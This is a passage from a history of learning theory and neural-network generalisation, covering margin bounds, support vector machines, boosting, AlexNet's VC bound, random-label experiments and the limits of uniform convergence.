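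To find out why, Caruana and colleagues compared a network of 800 hidden units, at each stage of its training, with the best networks of smaller sizes. Its predictions first came closest to those of the best 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit one, and so on. Early stopping could therefore leave a large network behaving much like a small one. On a simple curve-fitting problem, conjugate gradient was faster than plain gradient descent and reached a lower training error, but overfitted far more. A network's VC dimension is the same whichever method trains it, so it cannot explain the difference.

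Others had reported similar results earlier. Caruana and colleagues quote Martin and Pittman, whose 1991 work on hand-printed letters and digits found "only marginal and inconsistent indications that constraining net capacity improves generalization".

### Breiman's questions and Bartlett's answer

In his 1995 essay, Breiman listed important questions about neural networks that were still largely unanswered. The first two were why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit the data and what their effective number of parameters is. He thought the field needed far fewer theorems and more scientific inquiry.

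The following year, a theorem partly answered his first question. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, started from the observation that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights. He pointed out that VC theory only counts mistakes, and so ignores part of the information in the training results. A network's output is a real number whose sign gives the answer, and training on squared error pushes it towards +1 or −1. Most training examples therefore end up on the correct side of zero by some margin γ.

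Bartlett replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, a version that takes the margin into account. It is the largest number of points to which the class can give every pattern of labels while keeping each output at least γ above or below a reference value for that point. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ share of training examples not correct by a margin of γ + √( (2/n)( d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ) ) )

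where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. In a network with small weights, no single unit can change the output much, so the network cannot produce large swings on many points independently. For a network with one hidden layer and k bounded inputs, Bartlett showed that d grows roughly in proportion to A⁶ log k/γ⁴, where A limits the total size of the weights entering any unit. The number of hidden units does not appear. A class of networks with unlimited units can have an infinite VC dimension and still satisfy this guarantee.

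Bartlett's result is consistent with Baum and Haussler's lower bound, which holds for any learning method but concerns worst-case sources of data. His upper bound on the error is low only if a network with small weights gets most of the training examples right by a clear margin, and on a worst-case source training may find no such network. Vapnik had already used margins to estimate the error of linear rules, and the idea became the basis of support vector machines.

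The new bound predicted performance no better than the old ones. With the 60,000 pictures of MNIST and δ = 5%, a fat-shattering dimension of only 100 makes the added term 99 percentage points, and doubling A multiplies d by 64. The bound was more successful as an explanation. Weight decay and early stopping both keep the weights small, and the bound gave a reason why this could work in networks with more weights than examples. Caruana and colleagues later found that backpropagation typically produced smaller weights than conjugate gradient in their own networks, as Bartlett's account would suggest.

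### Whether designers followed the theory

The order of events suggests that practice often came before theory. Widrow's rule of ten examples per weight predates Baum and Haussler's paper by two years, and that paper cites learning methods from 1987 that push unneeded weights towards zero. Bartlett described weight decay and early stopping as popular heuristics that his theorem supported. For the principle of using few free parameters, LeCun cited his own earlier experiments and work on the entropy of networks, which is a different theory from that of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The origin of weight decay is less clear, because Guyon and colleagues trace it to Vapnik's 1982 book. They also provide the best example of theory guiding a design decision, since their guaranteed error was lowest at the right amount of weight decay.

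The theory's general advice to match a model's capacity to the data was helpful when builders controlled capacity through shared weights, weight decay or early stopping. The advice to count weights was misleading and would have ruled out both the zip-code network and the classifier with 66,049 weights. Holden and Niranjan (1994) asked whether the bounds could serve as a practical design tool, and called the sample sizes from the early results "rather impractical". In *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* (2014), Bottou, who had worked with Guyon and Vapnik on the 1991 experiments, still regarded the theory as a major conceptual breakthrough, but wrote that its theorems often give very loose bounds on practical problems. A validation set could give builders a more useful answer about whether a particular network was too large.

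## 1992–2011: Support vector machines ahead of neural networks

People building neural networks could not use VC bounds to choose a network's size, but in the 1990s learning theory helped produce two new methods, the support vector machine and boosting. Vapnik (1999) writes in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that the theory was pure analysis until support vector machines made it a tool for creating practical algorithms. By about 2000 these methods had largely displaced neural networks in machine-learning research, and the people involved still dispute why.

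### How a support vector machine works

Take the task of separating sevens from all other digits. Each picture is a list x of pixel values with a label y, which is +1 for a seven and −1 for anything else. A linear rule answers with the sign of w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values. If one such rule gets every training picture right, usually many others do too. A support vector machine picks the rule whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest pictures on either side. This distance is the margin. If we scale w so that the nearest pictures score exactly +1 or −1, the margin equals 1/‖w‖, and the machine has to

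minimise ‖w‖²/2 subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training picture i

The pictures that lie exactly at the margin are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting all the other pictures and retraining would give the same rule.

Most problems need a curved boundary. The machine can get one by drawing a flat boundary in a space of additional features, such as products of pixels. For pictures of 256 pixels and products of up to four of them, Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, put the number of features at about a billion, far too many to compute for every picture. In 1992 Boser, Guyon and Vapnik found a way round this. Training and the finished rule use only dot products between pairs of pictures, and a function of the original pixels, the kernel, gives the dot product in the larger space directly. One such kernel is

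K(u, v) = (u·v + 1)^d

With two pixels and d = 2, the kernel K(u, v) = (u·v + 1)² expands to the dot product of two lists of six features. The list for u is 1, √2u₁, √2u₂, u₁², u₂² and √2u₁u₂, and the list for v has the same form. The trained classifier outputs the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b, where the sum runs over the support vectors and training sets the weights αᵢ.

Cortes and Vapnik added a way to handle data that no boundary separates perfectly. Each picture may fall short of the margin by an amount ξᵢ, and the machine minimises

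‖w‖²/2 + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The builder chooses a constant, C, that sets how heavily the loss penalizes training examples that fall short of the margin. Unlike a count of training mistakes, this loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex.

### A bound without a count of parameters

With a billion weights and a few thousand pictures, any bound based on the number of weights would be vacuous. The support vectors provide another route. Suppose we leave out one of the n training pictures, train on the rest and test on the missing one. If that picture was not a support vector, the boundary stays where it was and the machine classifies the picture correctly. Over all n such trials, the number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the number of support vectors. Averaged over many samples, this leave-one-out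 error matches the true error of a machine trained on n − 1 pictures, so

expected true error ≤ expected number of support vectors / n

The number of features does not appear. A related argument uses capacity. If all the pictures lie within a ball of radius R, the rules that separate them with a margin of at least ρ have a VC dimension of at most about R²/ρ² + 1, however many features there are. Maximising the margin is then a form of structural risk minimisation. (As with weight decay, this capacity depends on the training pictures, a gap that later theorems like Bartlett's closed.)

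Cortes and Vapnik tried kernels of different degrees on a US Postal Service collection of 7,300 training and 2,000 test pictures. They trained one classifier for each digit and chose the digit whose classifier gave the highest score.

| Degree d | Features (their estimate) | Support vectors per classifier | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 10⁹ | 165 | 4.3% |
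| 7 | 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3% |

Going from degree 2 to degree 7 multiplied the number of features by more than a hundred billion without any sign of overfitting. Cortes and Vapnik also calculated the bound on test error, using the observed number of support vectors in place of the expected number. The bound was at most 3% for each single-digit classifier, and none had a test error above 1.5%. This was much closer than anything the theory had given for neural networks, though the bound could be calculated only after the machine had been trained.

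Vapnik's 1999 account makes theory's role in producing support vector machines seem clearer than it was. Cortes and Vapnik date the solution for maximum-margin boundaries to 1965, three years before VC theory was first announced. The theory later gave researchers a reason to trust such boundaries in very high-dimensional feature spaces, which made the kernel worth trying.

### Digits again

Human readers got 2.5% of the postal digits wrong, LeCun's specialised network LeNet-1 got 5.1% wrong, and the best ordinary two-layer network got 6.6% wrong. Every support vector machine of degree 2 or higher made fewer errors than both networks, although Cortes and Vapnik had centred, straightened and smoothed the pictures first.

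The larger test used pictures from NIST, essentially the dataset later called MNIST. A support vector machine with a degree-4 polynomial kernel and no preprocessing misread 1.1%. According to the results on LeCun's website, LeNet-1 misread 1.7% and its successor LeNet-4 also 1.1%. LeNet-4's architecture was the result of a series of experiments, and its layers used the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. The support vector machine used no information about which pixels were neighbours, so it would have done equally well if somebody had scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. LeCun and Vapnik, who came from the two rival camps, published the comparison together with nine colleagues in *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995).

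Neural networks were faster. A support vector machine has to compare each new picture with its support vectors, and the ten NIST classifiers had about 18,000 in total. Burges and Schölkopf made such a machine 22 times faster by approximating its boundary with fewer vectors. They also used knowledge of images to improve its accuracy, by adding slightly shifted copies of the support vectors to the training set, and reached an error rate of 1.1%. The two methods remained close in accuracy on digits. By 2003 the best support vector machine had an error rate of 0.56% on MNIST, and a convolutional network (LeCun's type, with shared weights) had an error rate of 0.4%.

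### Boosting

Boosting began as a question within PAC learning. A PAC learner must be able to push its error as low as the user likes. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Valiant asked about weak learners, which only have to do slightly better than a coin toss, for instance with an error of 40% on every possible source of examples. If a class of functions has a weak learner, does it also have a PAC learner? Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it does, and his proof was a recipe:

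1. Train the weak learner on ordinary examples to get a first rule.
2. Select examples so that the first rule is right on exactly half of them, and train a second rule on these.
3. Train a third rule on examples where the first two disagree.
4. Let the three rules vote.

If each rule has an error of at most a on its own source of examples, the vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³. Three rules with 40% error give a vote with at most 35.2%. The builder can then treat the vote as the weak learner and repeat the recipe. After five levels, the error is below 3%, using up to 243 rules. The proof relies on the distribution-free definition, which requires the weak learner to work on every source of examples, including the artificial ones created in steps 2 and 3. The same requirement had made sample-size bounds so pessimistic.

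Engineers at AT&T soon applied the method to neural networks. Three copies of LeNet-4 combined this way had an error rate of 0.7% on the NIST digits, lower than that of a single network or the support vector machine of the time.

In 1995 Yoav Freund and Schapire published a simpler version, AdaBoost. It gives every training example a weight, equal at first. In each round it trains a weak rule, measures the rule's weighted error ε, and gives the rule a vote of

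α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and of each correct one by e^(−α), and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the next rule concentrates on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. If every rule beats a coin toss by at least γ, the training error after T rounds is at most e^(−2γ²T). With 1,000 examples and rules that are right 60% of the time, 346 rounds are enough to eliminate training mistakes. Boosting is the clearest case of learning theory leading to a practical method, since nobody was using such a procedure before Schapire answered the theoretical question.

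### Test error that kept falling

Each round of boosting adds another rule, so the combined rule grows more complex. By the usual reasoning about capacity, boosting should stop early. In 1998 Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee published an experiment that contradicted this advice. They boosted decision trees on 16,000 examples of printed letters. The training error reached zero after five rounds, when the test error was 8.4%. The test error then fell to 3.3% after 100 rounds and 3.1% after 1,000, by which time the combined rule contained more than two million decision nodes.

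Their explanation was the margin again. In a vote, the margin of an example is the share of votes for the right answer minus the share for the most popular wrong one. A training error of zero means only that every margin is positive. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples still had margins of 0.5 or less, and after 100 rounds none did. So the training set still had something to teach the machine after the last mistake was gone. Schapire and colleagues proved that, for weak rules from a finite class H and any level θ,

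true error ≤ share of training examples with margin ≤ θ + a term of order √( ln n · ln|H| / (nθ²) )

with high probability. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. They acknowledged that it was too loose to predict actual error rates.

Breiman tested the explanation by designing a variant of boosting that achieved larger margins than AdaBoost, but its test errors were generally higher. Lev Reyzin and Schapire found in 2006 that the variant had also used deeper trees, which the bound penalises through |H|, so Breiman's result did not refute the theorem. But it did show that maximising the margin alone does not guarantee a lower test error. AdaBoost also overfits when many training labels are wrong, because it puts more and more weight on the mislabelled examples. Even so, by 1998 researchers had a well-documented case of a model that fitted its training data perfectly and kept improving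 on test data as it grew. Cosma Shalizi, in *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), notes that later attempts to explain how large networks generalise go back to this work on margins.

### Two bets

Larry Jackel headed the Bell Labs department where LeCun and Vapnik worked. On 14 March 1995, he and Vapnik signed a handwritten sheet with two bets, each for a fancy dinner, and LeCun signed as witness. Reproductions of the sheet survive.

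In the first bet, Jackel predicted that by 14 March 2000 people would understand quantitatively why big neural networks trained on large databases work reasonably well, with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik predicted that they would not, and added that he would still win if he found the explanation himself. Jackel lost. Bartlett's 1996 theorem did state conditions and a bound, but the bound was vacuous for networks of practical size.

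In the second, Vapnik bet that by 14 March 2005 nobody in his right mind would still use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. He lost too, because convolutional networks still had the best results on handwriting. A handout by Vapnik, apparently from about 2004, lists neural networks next to support vector machines and boosting as methods that can generalise in high-dimensional spaces. Shalizi, reviewing Vapnik's book on the theory, had described him as "almost hurt" that something as unanalytical as a neural network could sometimes outperform machines built on his principles.

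Vapnik was right that the theory would not arrive in time, but wrong to expect people to stop using networks without it.

### Why neural networks fell from favour

Few people dispute that support vector machines moved ahead of neural networks in this period. Shalizi recalls neural networks virtually disappearing from the proceedings of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). In a 2003 paper, Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft reported that the organisers of the 2000 conference had observed a negative correlation between acceptance and the words "neural networks" in a submission's title, and a positive one for "support vector machines".

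In an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, LeCun says that neural networks performed well but became a "topic of mockery" because their theory was unsatisfactory, while researchers favoured methods that were easier to analyse. He made a similar argument in a 2007 talk, *Who is Afraid of Non-Convex Loss Functions?*, saying that insisting on convexity often makes models too large or training too slow.

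The argument resumed in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a NIPS award for a 2007 paper on speeding up kernel methods. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, which had produced real advances in metallurgy and glass-making alongside false theories. He thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing but not for systems that affect health care or public debate, and he asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain why methods work. LeCun answered online with *Yann Response*, the source of his charge that a preference for provable guarantees had driven out neural networks. He also rejected the comparison with alchemy, because engineering often comes before the theory that explains it. Rahimi had not asked anyone to abandon methods that lacked guarantees, so part of LeCun's reply applied to earlier opponents rather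 than to him.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, gives a more practical explanation. He thinks the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. In a podcast that Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes, he also concedes that rival methods were easier for a novice to apply and did as well or better on many problems. The postal results support this concession, because a researcher without LeCun's skill in designing networks got lower errors from a support vector machine. Later events support his point about computers and data. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares LeCun's 1998 network, which had 60,000 parameters, with AlexNet, the network from Hinton's group that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet had a similar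 design but 60 million parameters, and it needed graphics processors and more than a million labelled images.

Hinton's explanation accounts for why networks did not pull far ahead before about 2010, but not for how researchers treated networks that were already winning. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints an interviewer's recollection, from around 2003, that the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller told him the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. In 2007 NIPS turned down a workshop on deep learning, but the organisers held it anyway and hundreds of people attended. The shortage of data was itself partly a result of what researchers believed. Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, recalls that people at the time "did not believe in data", and a mentor told her she was taking the idea too far.

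Part of the resistance had little to do with learning theory. LeCun tells Mitchell about a paper he submitted to a computer-vision conference in 2011, on a network that matched or beat the best results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviews were very negative, and reviewers asked why anyone would learn features that could be designed by hand. LeCun had worked outside the field from about 1996 to 2001. AT&T had split up, which separated his group from the engineers who sold its cheque readers, and another company received the patents on convolutional networks.

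The theoretical case against neural networks was mostly about optimisation. VC theory gave no general reason to prefer a support vector machine with a billion features to a network with small weights. But support vector machines had a convex training problem, so they were guaranteed to find the best solution, whereas theorists had proved that training even small networks is intractable in the worst case. Many people also assumed that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima. Hinton says in an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024) that people believed this for many years without checking whether it happened. Lawrence and colleagues had already reported in 1996 that larger networks were easier to train. LeCun says in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that experimental results, not theorems, finally changed people's minds.

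The preference for methods backed by theory therefore probably reduced the number of people working on networks, and with it the demand for large datasets. It is less likely to have delayed the 2012 result by a decade, because Nvidia released the software that opened its graphics processors to general computing only in late 2006, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. The winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests used support vector machines, and nobody entered a deep network until 2012.

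### Theory in favour of simple training

Theorists did not all take the side of convex methods and exact solutions. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet brought computing time into the analysis of error. They split the excess error, the gap between a trained model and the best possible one, into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

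These three errors match the three questions that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had separated, about the hypothesis class, the sample and the computer's search. The optimisation error is the error left when training stops before reaching the minimum. It makes sense to train until this error is negligible when examples are scarce, but when examples are plentiful and time is short, a builder may do better to optimise less precisely and use more data.

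This favours stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each example instead of going through the whole training set first. It needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ to get within ρ of the minimum, while ordinary gradient descent needs only about ln(1/ρ). But each of its steps takes the same time however large the training set is. Bottou and Bousquet calculated the time needed to bring the estimation and optimisation errors down to a level ε. This time grows like 1/ε for stochastic gradient descent and like ln²(1/ε)/ε^(1/α) for ordinary gradient descent, where α lies between ½ and 1 depending on the problem. Stochastic gradient descent is therefore faster once ε is small enough.

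Bottou illustrated the result by training a linear support vector machine on 781,265 news stories. A standard program took 23,642 seconds to reach a test error of 6.02%, while stochastic gradient descent reached the same error in 1.4 seconds.

The analysis assumed convex losses, so it proved nothing about neural networks, but LeCun's group had trained them by stochastic gradient descent since the 1980s. The analysis also showed a weakness of kernel methods at scale. A table of kernel values for every pair of ImageNet's 1.4 million contest images would have about two trillion entries. The team that won the 2010 contest avoided the table by using linear support vector machines on hand-designed features, and trained them by stochastic gradient descent.

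## 2012–2020: Large networks and the failure of the bounds

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had fifty parameters for every training image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories. Contest entries could name five categories for each test photograph, and an answer counted as wrong only if none of the five was right. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on ImageNet's full collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, so most of the lead did not depend on the averaging or the additional images.

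The network's makers worried about its size. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per parameter. They thought this was too little to prevent considerable overfitting, and wrote on their slides, "It overfits a lot." One remedy was to train on random crops of the photographs and their mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies of each photograph were very similar. Without this, they wrote, they would have had to use much smaller networks. The other remedy was dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half each time an image is presented in training, so that no unit can rely on particular others. They also used a little weight decay and found that it lowered the training error, which a method of capacity control should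 not do.

Krizhevsky and colleagues used the theory's vocabulary, reasoning in terms of capacity and overfitting. But the memory of their graphics processors and the training time they were willing to accept were the main limits on the size of their network, and they expected faster processors and bigger datasets to improve the results.

### The VC bound for AlexNet

Baum and Haussler's formula applied to threshold units. AlexNet uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the kind that turns negative sums into zero. For networks of such units with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the VC dimension is at most of the order of W·L·log W. Leaving out the unknown constant and using logarithms to base 2, AlexNet's figure is

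60,000,000 × 8 × 26 ≈ 12 billion

or about 10,000 times the number of training images.

VC dimension concerns yes-or-no questions, so suppose that the network only has to decide whether a photograph shows a dog. The 1971 inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis needs the growth function for 2n examples, here 2.4 million. If the VC dimension is at least that large, the class can label some set of 2.4 million photographs in every possible way, so G(2n) = 2^(2n). Setting

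4 · 2^(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8) = δ

and solving for ε gives about √(16 ln 2), or 3.33. The theorem therefore guarantees that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 333 percentage points. The missing constant makes no difference, because every VC dimension above 2.4 million leads to the same result, and even a VC dimension equal to the number of parameters would be 25 times that. With a VC dimension of 12 billion, the formula of Blumer and colleagues for perfect fits would ask for about seven trillion photographs to guarantee an error below 10%.

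Bartlett and colleagues also showed that some networks come close to their upper limit. These networks work like lookup tables. A single weight stores the labels of many points as its binary digits, and the layers read off the digit for the given input. More layers can read more digits, which is where the factor L comes from. AlexNet's hypothesis class may contain functions nearly as contrived, but nothing suggests that gradient descent on photographs would find one. The factor L is also a poor guide to design. It makes the bound worse for deeper networks, yet Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of the middle convolutional layers, each with at most 1% of the parameters, lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

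### Larger networks with lower test errors

AlexNet differed from its rivals in too many ways to show what its size contributed. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports experiments in which Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro varied only the number of units. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, without weight decay or dropout. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. Extra units cannot improve the fit to the training pictures, so by the reasoning behind capacity control they should only raise the test error. But the test error kept falling as units were added, and did not rise even when the networks had more parameters than training examples.

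In 1996, Lawrence and colleagues had seen larger networks do better and attributed this to the difficulty of training small ones. That explanation does not fit the results of Neyshabur and colleagues, whose network with 32 units already classified every training example correctly. Larger networks might also have done better because they could represent the truth more closely. To exclude this, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with only four hidden units on MNIST and replaced every label, including those in the test set, with that network's answer. Four units were now enough to label every example correctly, yet the test error still fell as the networks grew past the size that fitted the training data. The researchers then made 5% of the labels random, which gave the large networks noise to fit, but found no significant overfitting. The experiments with altered labels used only 2,000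 training examples, which should have made overfitting easier.

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than network size was controlling capacity. A large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, and they thought most of these would do terribly on new data, yet gradient descent somehow found one that did well. Researchers now call a training method's preference for some solutions over others its implicit bias. Their best guess was that training favours small weights, and they drew an analogy with programs that predict how people will rate films. Such a program gives each person and each film a list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. Its builder can keep the lists short, or allow long lists and limit the size of the numbers. The second approach often predicts better and is easier to compute, and longer lists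 then generally help. They suggested that neural networks might work the same way, with the number of units corresponding to the length of the lists.

### Random labels

Neyshabur and colleagues had randomised 5% of the labels, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) went up to 100% in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, gave each a label drawn at random from the ten classes, and trained standard networks with the settings they used for the real labels. Although the random labels had no relationship to the images, the networks fitted them almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the real labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels had been scrambled, and images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, the Inception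 V3 network reached a training accuracy of 95.2% with its settings unchanged.

The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10. The AlexNet in the table is a small version of the original. Random cropping enlarges the training set, as it did for the original AlexNet.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, cropping and weight decay | Test accuracy, weight decay only | Test accuracy, neither | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
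|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 89.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | – | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | – | 50.4% | 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples has the same value for the true labels and the random ones, because the network and the images are the same. With random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%, so any correct bound of this kind must be at least about 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the measured gap without regularisation was 14 points. A better proof can't fix this, because a tighter bound of this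 kind would be false for the random labels.

The argument also covers a more refined measure of capacity, the Rademacher complexity, which takes account of the training images but not of their labels. For a class H of functions with outputs +1 and −1, it is

R = average over random labels σ of the maximum over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)

Rademacher complexity, R, measures how well the best function in a class agrees with labels decided by coin tosses, so Zhang and colleagues had in effect measured it in their experiments. If the class can fit every random labelling, R equals 1. A standard theorem bounds the true error by the training error plus R plus a small term, so the bound is then at least 1 and vacuous. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out uniform stability, which measures how little a training method's result changes when one example replaces another in any dataset. Because the definition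 covers every dataset, uniform stability has the same value for true and random labels.

They supported the experiments with a simple theorem. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct points with d coordinates each. The construction projects the points onto a line, which puts them in order. It then gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the points, so that the unit affects only that point and those after it. Setting the output weights one at a time then corrects each point without disturbing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 102,352 weights are enough, and every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

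The evidence on regularisation is less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues wrote that explicit regularisation may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10 it added a few percentage points of accuracy, while networks of similar size but different architecture differed by more than 30 points. On ImageNet, however, Inception V3's accuracy on the first guess fell from 77.8% with all regularisers to 59.8% without any. That is still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but a loss of 18 points matters in practice. With weight decay, the small AlexNet failed to fit the random labels at all, so weight decay did restrict what the network could learn in training.

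### Memorising and learning patterns

In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that a network that can memorise random labels need not memorise when the labels are real. They found that networks learn the same easy examples early in run after run on real data, but much less so on random data. When only some of the labels are random, a network first learns simple patterns that hold across many examples, and its accuracy on new data peaks before it starts to memorise the exceptions. Dropout could also limit the memorising of noise with little loss of accuracy on real data.

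Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a small example of how gradient descent could produce this order. Four training examples each have a private feature, and all four share another feature that also predicts the label. A linear rule could memorise the data by using only the private features. But each step of gradient descent uses the average of the examples' gradients. Because the shared feature appears in all four examples and each private feature in only one, the weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast. When the rule fits the training data exactly, the shared feature contributes 80% of each output, and the rule also gets the right sign on an unseen fifth example. Without the shared feature, the same method fits each training example through its private feature and outputs zero for the fifth.

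Arpit and colleagues did not dispute that the networks could fit random labels, and their findings leave the argument against class-only bounds intact. The findings add a reason to look for the explanation in the data and the training method. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that the puzzle was older than the 2016 experiments, since decision trees can also memorise random data and still do well on real data. They do not find this puzzling in trees, because the usual method of building one groups examples by shared features and puts each example in its own group only when there is no similarity to use.

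### Bounds based on norms and margins

A bound can escape the argument from random labels if it depends on the trained weights, since a network may need larger weights to fit random labels than to fit real ones. Bartlett's 1996 theorem was of this type, but Zhang and colleagues note that it does not apply to ReLU networks. In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published a version for deep ReLU networks, *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, restate it in a form equivalent to the following. Leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

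true error ≤ share of training examples with margin ≤ γ + (B/(γ√n)) · s₁s₂…s_L · (Σ (t_k/s_k)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The margin of an example is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. B limits the length of an input. The spectral norm of layer k, s_k, is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input, and t_k measures how far training has moved those weights from their random starting values. The product of all the s_k limits how much a change in the input can change the network's scores. As in the 1996 theorem, a network whose scores change slowly compared with the margins has little capacity to memorise, and the number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

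Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky computed the bound for an AlexNet trained on true labels and on random labels, and found that it rose and fell with the generalisation gap. A bound that depends only on the class of networks cannot do this, because it is the same for both sets of labels. The weakness of the new bound is that it multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch any input. If each of five layers can stretch some input by a factor of 10, the product is 100,000, although few real inputs may be stretched nearly that much. Like its 1996 predecessor, the bound was far too large to predict an error rate.

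Zhang and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt norms as an explanation. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method that picks the solution with the smallest norm. On the raw pixels this norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they had processed the images with a filter, the norm rose to 390, but the error halved to 0.6%. (The comparison is rough, because the filter also changes the inputs to which the norm applies.)

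Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the bounds improve with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, stopping when the network got 99% of the training examples right by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. But with larger training sets, the weights moved further from their starting point and the product of the spectral norms grew, so the bounds rose in proportion to n^0.68 or faster. With ten times the data, the test error fell by almost two thirds, while the bound became nearly five times larger. These figures come from training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Even so, the older bounds based on counting parameters at least shrink with more data.

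### An example in which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, the method behind nearly all of these bounds. One can tighten such a bound by removing functions that training never picks. They constructed an example in which the bound stays vacuous even after removing every such function, although the remaining functions all have a tiny true error.

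Each input x in the example consists of a signal and noise. The signal points in one direction if the label y is +1 and in the opposite direction if it is −1. The noise is D random coordinates with a total squared length of about 32, where D is much larger than n. The weights of a linear rule start at zero, and one step of gradient descent adds y·x to them for each training example.

1. The signal parts of all the examples reinforce each other. On a new input, they contribute 4 to the score in favour of the right answer.
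2. The noise parts add up to a random direction, and the noise of a new input is almost perpendicular to it. Its typical contribution is 32√(n/D), or about 1 if D is a thousand times n. The rule then misclassifies fewer than one new input in 10,000.
3. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which contributes about 32 in the right direction. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.
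4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels. The contribution of 32 becomes −32 and the total about −28, so the rule gets every one of these altered examples wrong.
5. Reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original noise. The altered dataset is therefore as likely a training set as the real one.

Uniform convergence requires a single collection of datasets, with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, on which every function that training might produce has an observed error close to its true error. If δ is at most a quarter, the collection must contain many datasets together with their altered twins. The rule trained on one of these datasets has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the twin. The bound on the difference between observed and true error must therefore be at least almost 100%.

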